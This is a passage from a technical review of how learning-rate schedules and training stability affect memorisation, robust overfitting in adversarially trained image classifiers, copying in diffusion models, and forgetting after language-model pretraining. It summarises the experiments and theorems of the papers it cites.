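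Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, derived the weighting for inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For a bend at distance t from the centre, it is proportional to (1 − t)^(d+2), which at t = 0.5 is 0.125 in one dimension and 0.00024 in ten. Most of the data also lie near the surface in high dimensions. The outermost tenth of the radius contains 65% of the ball's volume in ten dimensions, compared with 10% in one.

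Stable solutions still generalise given enough data, but the amount needed grows exponentially with the input dimension d. Liang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the generalisation gap shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples. Halving the gap can therefore take 32 times as many examples in nine dimensions and 1,024 times as many in nineteen. For networks that keep their weights small through weight decay, the known upper bound on the gap shrinks as n^(−1/4) in any dimension.

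Liang and colleagues also saw this problem in trained networks. They trained a network of 2,048 units at a learning rate of 0.9 on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. Sharpness hovered near the threshold of 2.2, as the theory predicts, but the network's squared error against the noise-free function was 1.105, about equal to the variance of the noise. So the network reproduced the noise despite its flat minimum. Each unit was active on at most about 10% of the examples but had large weights. Liang and colleagues call this *neural shattering*, because the units break the dataset into small pieces.

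A run with weight decay and a learning rate of 0.01 had an error of 0.055, and all its units stayed active. That run changed both settings at once, but the lower learning rate would have loosened the limit on sharpness, so the improvement must come from weight decay.

### How the shape of the data matters

*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) argues that the protection stability gives depends on how easily flat surfaces can cut the data into small, separate pieces, a property it calls *shatterability*. The results above imply that stability should barely protect natural images, because they have thousands of input values, but images do not fill their input space evenly.

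Data on the surface of a sphere are the extreme case, because a flat plane can separate any single point from the rest. A unit can therefore be active on just one of n examples, and it then contributes about 1/n as much curvature as a similar unit active on all of them. Liang and colleagues proved that, on spherical data, a network with at most n units can fit any labels between −1 and 1 with a sharpness of at most 1 + 3/n. With 1,000 examples the bound is 1.003, so the fit is stable at every learning rate up to almost 2. A high learning rate alone does not protect against memorising wrong labels on such data.

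At the other extreme, the data lie on a few low-dimensional surfaces inside a much larger space. On a straight line, for example, every unit produces a bend at one point, however many dimensions surround the line. The researchers proved that the guarantee in this case depends on the dimension of the surfaces, not on the number of input values.

Two networks were trained on 50-dimensional data with the same recipe and noise of variance 1. The network trained on points spread over a sphere soon fitted the noise and had a squared error of 1.02 against the noise-free function. The network trained on points along 20 lines had an error of 0.07. Most units in the sphere network were active on under 10% of the data, while many in the other network were active on 10% to 40%.

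Real images fall between these cases. With 30,000 examples and the same target function, gradient descent quickly fitted noisy labels on random Gaussian inputs, but on MNIST digits it resisted fitting them for tens of thousands of steps. Errors on MNIST were larger for images that a flat surface could separate from most of the others, so unusual images are the least protected against noisy labels. In Feldman's account of long-tailed data, some of these images are also worth memorising if their labels are correct.

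### Which examples gain from a high rate

These theorems describe where training can settle, but not which examples a network fits along the way. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* by splitting a training run in two when it reached the edge of stability.

Kwag and colleagues trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 512 units to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images, full-batch gradient descent and a squared-error loss. When sharpness reached 200, the threshold for a learning rate of 0.01, they made two copies of the network and continued training one at 0.01 and the other at 0.005. The lower rate raised the threshold to 400, so sharpness in the second copy could grow again. Because the copies started with identical weights, any later difference came from the rate. The team compared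 the copies at equal values of learning rate times number of steps, so that the second would not look slower just because its steps were shorter.

They followed four groups of 50 images each:

| Group | How they chose or made it | Loss fell faster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Close to the average image of its class | after halving the rate |
| Boundary | Similar images belong to both classes about equally | after halving the rate |
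| Atypical | Typical images, pushed far away from the other class's average, with correct labels | at the original rate |
| Mislabelled | Typical images with the wrong label | at the original rate |

Keeping the higher learning rate sped up the fitting of atypical and mislabelled images, while halving it helped the network fit ordinary ones. The values are medians over five random seeds.

The self-stabilising correction explains the difference. At the edge, the weights drift towards lower sharpness as well as lower loss. The drift helps a group of images if it also lowers that group's loss. Kwag and colleagues measured this by how closely, on a scale from 0 to 1, the group's gradient lined up with the steepest direction. The atypical images came close to 1 as the run reached the edge, while boundary images stayed below 0.2. When the researchers pushed the atypical images just as far in random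 directions, their gradients no longer lined up and most of their advantage disappeared.

A group's gradient must also stay large for the group to gain from a higher rate. With cross-entropy, gradients shrink once the network classifies an image confidently, so the atypical images lost their influence while the mislabelled images kept theirs and were the only group to gain.

The experiment does not contradict the theorem of Qiao and colleagues, which limits how sharply a function of one variable can bend at a stable solution but does not cover how fast a network fits each example before reaching one. The network also did not need a narrow spike to fit 50 mislabelled images, because with 3,072 input values per image, a unit can isolate a few images while adding little sharpness. In a two-dimensional example, Kwag and colleagues found two units that were active on 88% and 75% of an atypical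 group but on at most 1.5% of the other points. The network had fitted that group before training reached the edge of stability.

This result weakens the simple account in which a high learning rate prevents memorisation until the rate is cut. Here the higher rate sped up the fitting of wrong labels, whereas Tanaka and colleagues found that a high rate kept networks from fitting them. They trained on minibatches, which add gradient noise that full-batch descent lacks. This suggests that noise did more than the stability limit to keep their networks from fitting wrong labels. The experiments also differ in the size of the cut and in the share of wrong labels, which was only 0.5% here.

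The pattern partly held in other settings. On cats and dogs, which look more alike, the boundary images were farthest from their class averages, and they gained from the higher rate instead. In a convolutional network, both the atypical and the mislabelled images gained, while in a small ResNet it was mainly the mislabelled ones. On subsets of ImageNet at 32 by 32 pixels, the atypical images still gained with two or three classes, but with five or ten classes every group did better after the cut. Splitting the run well after it had reached the edge also weakened the effect.

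Kwag and colleagues also attacked 50 test images near the class boundary, using ten PGD steps and a radius of 0.03. The network that stayed at the higher rate resisted the attack better when boundary images had dominated the steepest direction during training, while the network with the halved rate resisted better when atypical images had dominated. Each comparison used a single seed.

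## Local memorisation after the rate is cut, 2023 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers linked robust overfitting to overconfident labels, hard examples and sharp minima, but did not explain why a cut in the learning rate should trigger it. In 2023, Wang, Li and colleagues proposed in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* that a lower rate lets the network bend its decision boundary, the surface where its predicted class changes, in a small region around each altered training image. In their account, these bends make the network robust on training images but easier to attack on new ones.

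### A balance between training and attack

Wang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a game between an attacker, which alters the images, and a trainer, which updates the weights. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,000 epochs against a ten-step attack with a radius of 8/255. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy stayed level. With the usual tenfold cuts at epochs 100 and 150, robust accuracy on the training images rose to 94.67% by epoch 1,000, while test robustness fell. When they moved the cut to other epochs, the decline in test robustness moved with it.

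A constant rate does not always keep this balance. When Rice and colleagues started from a low rate, robust error on SVHN rose before any cut, so the level of the rate probably matters more than the cut itself.

The explanation relies on the distinction Ilyas and colleagues drew in 2019 between robust and non-robust features. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a *feature* is a number f(x) computed from the image x. It is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attack changes every image, within the radius, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. Suppose y · f(x) averages 1 for an animal's outline and 0.2 for a faint texture, and an attack can lower either average by 0.5. The outline's worst-case average is 0.5, so it is robust. The texture's is −0.3, so it is non-robust.

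According to Wang and colleagues, the attack adds non-robust features of another class. At a high learning rate, the network classifies an altered image correctly only if the remaining robust features are enough. It cannot learn the other altered images one by one, so training robustness stops rising.

To check that the altered images carry features of the wrong class, the researchers collected training images that fooled the network at epoch 60, relabelled each with the network's wrong answer, and continued ordinary training on them. The network still gave the true class for more than 55% of unaltered test images, and the result was similar when they started from epoch 1,000. With random labels, accuracy fell to about 10%. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the new labels were the network's own predictions, and training on those would disturb its existing skill much less than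 training on random labels.

### One pair of images

Before the learning rate is cut, an attack on a training photograph of a cat might add a faint dog-like pattern that makes the network classify it as "dog". The label is still "cat", so every update on this photograph pushes the network towards "cat", but the network fits it only after the cut. It does so by associating some of the dog-like pattern with the class "cat", which Wang and colleagues call a *false mapping*.

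The change that made the training photograph of the cat harder to attack also makes a test photograph of a dog easier to attack. Before the cut, an attack had to add features of another class, such as cat-like ones, to make the network answer "cat". After the cut, it can add the dog-like pattern that the network now associates with "cat". Wang and colleagues argue that such a pattern is easier to find because the attack starts from an image of a dog.

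Formally, a non-robust feature is falsely memorised if the network can fit it robustly on the training images after the learning rate is cut but could not before. A small perturbation can still reverse the feature on new images.

One difficulty is that accuracy on unaltered test images does not fall, and in their baseline run it rose from 81.6% at the most robust epoch to 84.7% at the end. If the network now classified dog-like patterns in general as "cat", it should also misclassify more ordinary photographs of dogs. The false mapping must therefore apply only to the exaggerated patterns that an attack produces, or only in parts of the input space that ordinary photographs do not reach.

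### Signs of a false mapping

The most direct test used images that the network could not fit at the high rate. Wang and colleagues altered training images with a 20-step attack on the epoch-60 network, kept those it misclassified, and tested versions of the network from epoch 150 onwards on them. These later networks classified fewer than 25% of the images correctly if the rate had not been cut, but most of them if it had. The gain did not carry over to test images, so the network had memorised something specific to the training set. The attack had a radius of 16/255, twice the one used in training, to extract stronger non-robust features and enough misclassified images. The result therefore covers harder images than those used in training.

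In another experiment, the researchers added non-robust features to the training images by shifting each one at most 4/255 in the direction that lowered the adversarial loss. They then continued adversarial training from epoch 100 for ten epochs. After a learning-rate cut, stronger additions caused larger drops in test robustness. The drops were much smaller without a cut.

If the attack can use falsely mapped features, altered test images should contain less of the class that the network mistakes them for. To test this, Wang and colleagues attacked test images using a network from late in training and kept the successful attacks. They then checked how often the epoch-60 network gave the same wrong answer, which happened less and less as robust overfitting progressed. Networks trained with the researchers' remedy for the same number of epochs showed a smaller decline, which suggests that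 the decline isn't only due to networks growing more different with further training.

The account also predicts that if a network often mistook attacked training cats for dogs before the cut, it should more often mistake attacked test dogs for cats afterwards. Across class pairs, the correlation between these opposite errors was close to zero without a cut and rose steadily after one. The *confusion matrix*, a table of how often each class is mistaken for each other class, also became more symmetric. One measure of its asymmetry, which is zero for a symmetric table, fell from at least 350 before the cut to at most 150 by epoch 200. The same signs appeared under cosine and linear decay.

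These two results are related and may have a simpler cause. At a high rate, the weights fluctuate, and a network can temporarily favour some classes over others. For example, 30% of attacked cats might be classified as dogs and 10% of attacked dogs as cats before the cut, with both errors settling at 20% afterwards. The table would then be symmetric, and the dog-to-cat error would have risen where the cat-to-dog error had been common. This would produce the predicted correlation without any false mapping. The timing fits this explanation, because the table became symmetric immediately after the cut, when test robustness is usually at its best.

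### The size of the cut and the strength of the attack

Wang and colleagues kept the attack unchanged and varied the learning-rate cut at epoch 100 from none to twentyfold. The larger the cut, the more robustness the network later lost.

They also kept the schedule fixed and varied the radius of the training attack from 0 to 20/255. The loss of robustness grew with the radius up to about 10/255 and then shrank. They explain both trends by the same two opponents. A weak attack adds few non-robust features, so the network has little to memorise. Ordinary training, with no attack, is the limiting case. A very strong attack changes the images so much that even a network trained at a low rate cannot fit them. Dong, Xu and colleagues had found something similar with random labels, which plain adversarial training could fit only at a very small radius.

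Ordinary training also does damage after a cut if some of the labels are wrong, as Tanaka and colleagues showed, so its contrast with adversarial training is less sharp than this suggests. An adversarial attack may turn correctly labelled data into examples that a network can fit only by memorising them.

### Restoring the balance

If a cut gives the trainer too much power, one can weaken the trainer or strengthen the attack. Wang and colleagues tried three methods. The simplest is a smaller cut. The next keeps a running average of the weights, made up at each update of 99.9% of the old average and 0.1% of the current weights, so it covers roughly the last 1,000 updates, or two and a half epochs. They added a penalty to the loss when the predictions of the current network differed from those of the averaged one:

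cross-entropy + λ · KL(current prediction, averaged prediction)

where KL measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last method raises the attack radius, but only after the cut.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is measured against AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. All rows except the first use the averaged weights.

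| Training | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, final epoch | Accuracy on unaltered images, final epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, tenfold cuts | 47.5% | 42.3% | 84.7% |
| Averaged weights, tenfold cuts | 49.9% | 43.8% | 84.9% |
| Averaged weights, fourfold | 50.4% | 47.0% | 85.4% |
| Averaged weights, 1.3-fold | 50.8% | 50.8% | 81.3% |
| Averaged weights and penalty, tenfold | 50.6% | 49.0% | 82.4% |
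| Averaged weights and penalty, 1.5-fold | 51.1% | 51.2% | 81.9% |
| Averaged weights, radius 12/255 after the cut | 51.0% | 47.7% | 80.3% |
| All three methods, 1.7-fold, radius 10/255 | 51.5% | 51.4% | 78.9% |

The final figure can exceed the best one because the researchers chose the best epoch on held-out images, using a weaker attack. Their main recipe, ReBAT, combines the penalty with a small cut in the learning rate, 1.5-fold for the ResNet-18. With a 1.3-fold cut, it almost removed the late decline on a wide ResNet too, where robust accuracy ended at 54.8% instead of 45.9%. On CIFAR-100 the final figure rose from 19.8% to 27.3%. ReBAT networks also fitted the altered images less closely, resisting attacks on about 65% of their training images by epoch 200, compared with over 80% for plain training.

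Most of the benefit remains without the penalty. Averaging the weights and cutting the rate by a factor of 1.3 came within half a percentage point of the full recipe. If the rate starts at 0.1 and both cuts are this small, it ends near 0.06, so the network never trains at a low rate.

Averaging the weights reduces their random movement without making individual images easier to fit. This helps to separate the early gain after a cut, which probably comes from less random movement, from the later harm of fitting individual images. Averaging would also explain why a twofold cut gave Wang and colleagues only slight overfitting and a better peak than a tenfold cut. When Rice and colleagues halved the rate without averaging, the peak was much worse.

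The success of these methods is only modest evidence for the game account, because adversarial weight perturbation, which its inventors justified by the flatness of the loss, fell only from 50.1% at its best to 49.9% at the end in the same comparison.

### Does the boundary bend around training images?

Wang and colleagues define the trainer's local fitting ability as its capacity to draw a complex boundary in a small region. They inferred this ability from the rise in training robustness and from the images that the network could fit only after a cut, without measuring the boundary itself. The argument risks being circular, because it uses the ability to explain better fitting after a cut, and better fitting is the main evidence for the ability.

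They cite the learning-order theorem of Li, Wei and Ma as theoretical support. In that theorem, a low rate favours patterns that are hard to fit but easy to generalise, which they identify with the non-robust features. The match is poor because the theorem's memorisable pattern is the same in the training and test data, so a network that learns it classifies new examples correctly. The features memorised after a cut in adversarial training do not help on new images. The theorem also does not model an attack. The result of Qiao and colleagues, in which a cut lets the network fit a narrow spike around one wrong label, is closer to their account, but it covers only networks with a single numeric input and a squared-error loss.

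In *On robust overfitting*, Tian and Mao (2023) saved a network at several points during adversarial training, used each checkpoint to alter all the training and test images, and trained a fresh network in the ordinary way on each altered training set. As robust overfitting set in between checkpoints 80 and 120, the fresh networks' error on the altered test images rose from 3.6% to 23.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 19% to 49% on CIFAR-100. The images altered by later checkpoints were therefore harder to generalise from, even for a network that had not been adversarially trained.

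Tian and Mao then ran the attack repeatedly on the same image from different random starting points within the radius. As training went on, the altered versions ended up closer to the original image but farther from one another, and the directions of the changes spread out. If the boundary were a flat plane, every attack should push the image the same way, straight towards the plane. Tian and Mao therefore conjecture that the spread in directions reflects a more crooked boundary. Because they measured this on test images, the added complexity, if they are right, extends beyond the neighbourhoods of training images, as false mapping requires. They did not isolate the effect of the learning rate.

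For networks with rectified units, *local complexity* is a more direct measure. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, and the local complexity at a data point is the density of region borders around it. Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked it while training perceptrons on MNIST, at 1,000 training points and 10,000 test and random points. Late in training, the borders moved away from the data, and the networks then began to resist PGD attacks without adversarial training. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports the same link between falling local complexity and rising robustness in a perceptron and two small language models.

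These results support the idea that a network is easier to attack where its function changes often near the data. But longer training made the function simpler around the data points, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues propose. Weight decay may account for some of the difference. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) gives a theoretical bound in which stronger weight decay lowers local complexity late in training, and Tian and Mao found that stronger weight decay narrowed the gap between training and test robustness.

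In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest decision-boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, then for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also calculated the boundary's curvature at these points. The boundaries of adversarially trained networks were farther from the images and much flatter than those of normally trained networks. The training method affected distance and curvature far more than the architecture or test accuracy did.

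That comparison shows the overall effect of adversarial training, but not the effect of cutting the learning rate. An adversarially trained network could have a flatter boundary than an ordinary network and still develop a more crooked one after a cut. Applying the method to training images shortly before and after a cut, with test images as a control, would directly test the claim of Wang and colleagues.

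### A proof that robust memorisation is cheap

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, proved that a network can do well on unaltered images and on attacked training images while failing on attacked test images. Their construction starts from an ordinary classifier that labels unaltered images correctly but is easy to attack. The new classifier gives each training image's label to everything within the attack radius of that image, and uses the ordinary classifier's answer everywhere else.

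In a two-dimensional example of this result, cats have a first coordinate of −1, dogs have a first coordinate of 1, and the second coordinate can be anything. The ordinary classifier labels a point "dog" whenever its first coordinate is above 0.9, and the attack can move a point by up to 0.5. One training dog is at (1, 0) and one test dog is at (1, 5).

| Point | Ordinary classifier | Classifier that memorises |
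|---|---|---|
| Training dog, unaltered (1, 0) | dog | dog |
| Training dog, attacked (0.5, 0) | cat | dog |
| Test dog, unaltered (1, 5) | dog | dog |
| Test dog, attacked (0.5, 5) | cat | cat |

A classifier with its boundary at zero would resist every attack of this size, so the problem has a robust solution. The memorising classifier is not robust, but this failure doesn't show up on unaltered test images or attacked training images.

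The theorem assumes that the two classes lie more than twice the attack radius apart and that an ordinary classifier of moderate size exists. Memorising N training examples with D input values each then takes extra weights roughly in proportion to N × D. For CIFAR-10, N × D is about 154 million, before constants and logarithms. For some data distributions that meet these assumptions, a classifier that resists attacks on new inputs needs a number of weights that grows exponentially with D. Memorising around the training points can therefore take far fewer weights than learning a robust rule. The exponential requirement is a worst case, and natural images may need far fewer weights.

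Li and Li trained wide ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 to test whether network size matters in practice. Increasing the width tenfold raised accuracy on attacked images (robust accuracy) from 64.2% to 99.6% on the training set, but only from 43.4% to 50.1% on the test set. Accuracy on unaltered test images stayed between 82.6% and 86.1%.

The construction explains a gap between training and test robustness, but not a decline in test robustness. If the network changes its predictions only within the attack radius of training images, its predictions near test images don't change, and robust test error should stay level. The false mappings of Wang and colleagues explain the decline, because in their account memorising one image changes how the network responds to a pattern in other images.

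The theorem also shows only that such a network exists. In a separate proof, Li and Li followed gradient descent on artificial images, each with one patch of real signal and other patches of random noise. The network first learned part of the signal, then fitted the altered images using the noise in each one, because the attack had removed most of their signal. A simulation with 20 training examples ended with 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% accuracy on unaltered test data and 17.5% robust test accuracy.

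### Images that the network cannot learn robustly

A rival account is that particular training images are the cause. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and examined each at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18s got the same 5,217 training images wrong. The number that all 60 networks got wrong was 8,979 for a small MobileNet and 1,559 for a wide ResNet, so which images are unlearnable depends on the network as well as the data.

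The researchers then built training sets from images that all the networks had learned and replaced up to 20% of them with unlearnable ones. Under plain adversarial training, robust test accuracy fell further as the share of unlearnable images rose. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they controlled how many unlearnable images each network saw.

Their theorem uses artificial images similar to those of Li and Li, except that a few carry a signal the network cannot represent. Robust test error tends to zero without those few images, but when they are included, the network memorises random noise to fit their labels. An attack on new images can then imitate that noise strongly enough to drown out the signal the network has learned. This proves, in a simplified setting, the step missing from Li and Li's construction, that memorising one image makes others easier to attack.

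The theorem also covers *adversarial distillation*, in which the network learns to match a robust teacher network's class probabilities on altered images. A teacher that is confident about the unlearnable images causes the same damage as the original labels, while an uncertain one prevents it. Lee and Chung compared two teachers using five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images by its entropy, which is 0 for complete certainty and about 2.3 when all ten classes are equally likely. Robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points with the teacher at 0.06 and by 0.5 points with the one at 1.88. The averaged network of Wang and colleagues may help for the same reason, since it also acts as a teacher that is not yet certain about the hardest images.

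*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) illustrates how hard images affect their neighbours with a small experiment, in which a network with 1.3 million weights learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. Training on all the points, rather than only the easy ones, made the boundary more crooked around the hard points. It also made the network easier to attack on the easy points.

Neither Li and Li nor Lee and Chung explain the role of the learning rate. In both proofs, the time needed to learn the real signal or memorise noise is inversely proportional to the rate, so a cut would delay memorisation instead of bringing it on. Both proofs use full-batch gradient descent at a small constant rate, which leaves out minibatch noise. That noise probably did much to keep the networks of Tanaka and colleagues from fitting wrong labels at a high rate. It could also keep a network from fitting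 its unlearnable images until the rate falls, but neither paper tests this.

### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the decline to the network relying less on features that classes share. Cars and trucks both have wheels, so wheels help a network tell a car from a cat, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. While the loss is high, using wheels helps reduce it. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof. An attack that damages those few features then succeeds more easily.

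To measure this, they calculated how much each last-layer feature contributed to the correct class's score on attacked test images. They then averaged these contributions for each class, compared the averages between classes, and added up the positive similarities, which total at most 90 for ten classes.

| Training radius | Similarity, best epoch | Similarity, last epoch | Robust test accuracy, best epoch | Robust test accuracy, last epoch |
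|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 31.3% | 28.1% |

Similarity between classes fell sharply as robustness declined. At larger radii, the network learned fewer shared features at first and lost fewer later, which could also explain why overfitting shrinks beyond about 10/255. At a radius of 2/255, where there is little robust overfitting, the similarity barely changed.

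The two declines occur together, but the measurements don't establish which causes the other. A network that recognises each training image by its own details would also rely less on features that several classes share, so the decline in shared features could result from memorisation. Wei, Guo and Wang expect the network to memorise altered training images at the same stage. They link the decline in shared features to a low training loss. Cutting the learning rate makes the training loss drop, so a cut could trigger the change.

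## Diffusion and language models, 2022 to 2026

Almost all the experiments described so far used classifiers, which memorise an example by learning its listed label. Generative models can memorise more literally, by reproducing a training photograph or someone's phone number. Results from diffusion and language models only partly match the classifier pattern.

### Why a perfectly trained diffusion model copies its data

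A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It learns to do this from training examples with noise added. Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, write a noisy version of an example x as

y = μx + σξ

where ξ is random noise from a normal distribution, σ sets its strength, and μ is a factor that shrinks the original. For each y, the network should output (μx − y)/σ², which points from the noisy version back towards the original. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and this target. Researchers call the method *denoising score matching*, because the best possible output is the *score*, the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's probability density.

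The same y could have come from several training examples, some more likely than others. The squared error is smallest when the network averages over them:

s*(y) = (μ · Σ wᵢxᵢ − y) / σ²

where wᵢ is the probability that y came from the training example xᵢ. It is proportional to exp(−(y − μxᵢ)²/2σ²).

Suppose the training set holds only the values −1 and 1, μ is 1, and the network has to denoise y = 0.1:

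| Noise strength σ | Probability that y came from 1 | Best estimate of the original | Slope of s* halfway between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.99 | 600 |
| 0.1 | over 0.999 | 1.00 | 9,900 |

The best estimate lies between the two training values when the noise is strong, and is almost exactly the nearer one when the noise is weak. Generation ends with weak noise, so if a network minimised the training loss exactly, the last steps would move every sample onto a training example and the network would generate only copies.

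A classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new images. Marion and Wu (2026) emphasise in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model with a perfect fit to its training data cannot generate new images. Working diffusion models mostly do generate new images, so something must keep them from a perfect fit.

### How a large learning rate can prevent copying

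The last column of the table suggests one obstacle. When the noise is weak, the exact solution is extremely steep between training examples, and a high learning rate limits how sharply a network can bend at a stable minimum. Wu and colleagues adapted Qiao and colleagues' proof to denoising score matching, for two-layer networks and one-dimensional data.

They again measure a function by a weighted sum of its slope changes. At a stable minimum, this sum is at most 1/(2η) plus terms that vanish as the loss approaches zero. When the noise is weak, any network with a low enough loss has a sum of at least μn²Δ/(2048σ²), where σ is the noise strength, n is the number of training values and Δ is the smallest gap between them. The two bounds conflict once η exceeds 4096σ²/(μn²Δ), so above that rate training cannot settle arbitrarily close to the exact solution. Because this threshold shrinks with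 σ², any fixed learning rate is too high for exact copying when the noise is weak enough.

The proof also works for gradient descent on the exact loss, so the protection here comes from the step size, not gradient noise.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea with a two-layer network of 1,000 units. They trained the network for proportionally more epochs at lower rates, so that slow training would not explain the difference. Higher rates left the network farther from the exact solution, both on 20 numbers drawn from a normal distribution and on ten-dimensional data.

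They then trained a diffusion model on ten points in the plane, also drawn from a normal distribution, and generated new points from it. At a learning rate of 0.05, the new points lay close to the ten training points, while at a rate of 2 they were spread more like the normal distribution.

The true distribution was normal, which made this success easier. At high learning rates, the learned score became nearly linear, and a linear score always generates a normal distribution, so the lost detail did no harm. Photographs are far from normally distributed, and Wu and colleagues say their results do not guarantee better samples at higher rates.

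At a fixed learning rate, the generated points resembled the training data less in 400 dimensions than in 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the wider spacing between points. The result seems to conflict with the regression results of Liang and colleagues, where stability gave less protection in more dimensions. But the 400-dimensional network seemed to have learned little more than a normal distribution, so it may simply have underfitted.

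### Stopping before copying begins

Marion and Wu, who worked on the 2025 theorem, now argue that early stopping largely explains why large diffusion models rarely copy. They cite two 2025 studies, by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues, in which the number of steps before copying grew in proportion to the number of training examples. If copying starts after 100,000 steps with 2,000 images, it should start after 100 million steps with 2 million images, which is more than most training budgets allow.

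Marion and Wu checked this on subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They took memorisation to start when test loss began to diverge from training loss. When they plotted progress against steps per training image, the curves for different dataset sizes coincided until that point. Larger networks started memorising sooner, but their best images before then were better.

They also trained at four learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0004, just below the rate at which training diverged. Higher rates delayed memorisation only when training time was measured as the number of steps multiplied by the rate. Suppose copying starts at step 400,000 at the lowest rate and at step 30,000 at a rate 40 times as high. That is much sooner in actual steps, but it counts as a delay because a proportional speed-up would have put the start at step 10,000. The sweep is therefore weak evidence that a high rate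 prevents copying.

Higher learning rates and smaller batches both gave better images at the best point before copying began. These gains appeared during training, while the stability theorem describes only where training ends. Measures of image quality can't replace a direct check for copies, because the distance between generated and real images was almost the same for training and test images even after the model had started to copy.

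Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, found similar scaling in artificial data. Each example was a grid of 36 black or white cells divided into groups, and a rule set whether each group had an even or odd number of black cells. They could therefore count how many generated grids obeyed the rule and how many were copies. With groups of three cells and 4,096 training grids, a small diffusion model learned the rule after about 10,000 steps. They estimated from a fitted formula that copying starts at about 460,000 steps. In between, the model generated grids that were both valid and new.

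Doubling the number of grids multiplied the time to copying by about 2.2 but barely changed the time needed to learn an easy rule. The rule was much harder to learn with larger groups. Models took about 100,000 steps to learn it with groups of four, and did not learn it within a million steps with groups of nine or more cells. The valid grids that these last models produced at the end were mostly copies. Early stopping therefore helps only if the model learns the general pattern before it starts to copy. The same team also trained a small GPT, which generates the cells one at a time, as a language model generates words. It followed the same sequence, but by the team's formula it began copying at about 6,700 steps.

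### One pass over the data

The largest language models train on so much text that they see most of it only once. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) compared single and repeated passes using images. They trained a ResNet-18 on sets of 10,000 to 5 million images, with each run processing 5 million images counting repeats, so the network saw the smallest set 500 times and the largest once. In the single-pass run, the gap between training and test error vanished.

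When every batch is new, the model's loss on a batch, measured before it updates on that batch, is also an estimate of its loss on unseen data. Training loss and test loss therefore nearly coincide, and a cut in the learning rate is unlikely to lower one while raising the other. The noisy quadratic model, which draws fresh examples at every step, fits this setting much better than it fits an image classifier trained for 200 epochs.

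D'Angelo and colleagues explain weight decay in similar terms for language models trained with Adam for a single pass over the data. They argue that it changes the effective learning rate, and so the balance between fast progress and low noise, rather than preventing overfitting.

Learning-rate decay at the end of pretraining, the first and longest phase of a language model's training, is thus mainly a way to lower the loss, but it also affects how well the model withstands later changes.

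### The final decay and later fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers usually *fine-tune* a model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Many also *quantise* it, rounding its weights so they take up less memory. Both can damage what the model learned earlier. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how the pretraining schedule affects this damage in models of 20 to 150 million weights, pretrained on up to 192 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

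Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model at many learning rates, then measured its loss on the new data and on pretraining data. They call a rise in loss on the pretraining data forgetting. A good starting model reaches a low loss on the new data with little forgetting.

In one set of runs, the learning rate stayed constant after warm-up and then fell to 10% of its peak. For a model of 60 million weights trained on 192 billion tokens, the best length for this decay depended on the goal:

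| Decay as a share of training | Tokens processed during decay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.4 billion | lowest pretraining loss |
| 10% | 19.2 billion | lower loss than with 20% after rounding the weights to 4 bits |
| 5% (shortest tried) | 9.6 billion | best trade-off between learning and forgetting when fine-tuned on program code |

A higher peak learning rate also helped. Pretraining loss was lowest at a peak rate of about 0.0003, but higher rates gave a better trade-off after fine-tuning. Damage from 4-bit rounding kept falling as the peak rate rose to 0.003, the highest tested. The fine-tuning benefit appeared under both cosine decay and the constant-then-decay schedule.

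Watts and colleagues did not test a linear decay to zero over the whole run. Li, Yumer and Ramanan found almost no difference between linear and cosine decay on CIFAR-10, but they did not fine-tune their models. Yano and colleagues recommend omitting even a short decay when pretraining models that will be fine-tuned.

The explanation is sharpness. Fine-tuning moves the weights some distance d in some direction. If κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss along that direction and the model starts near a minimum, then

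rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · d² · κ

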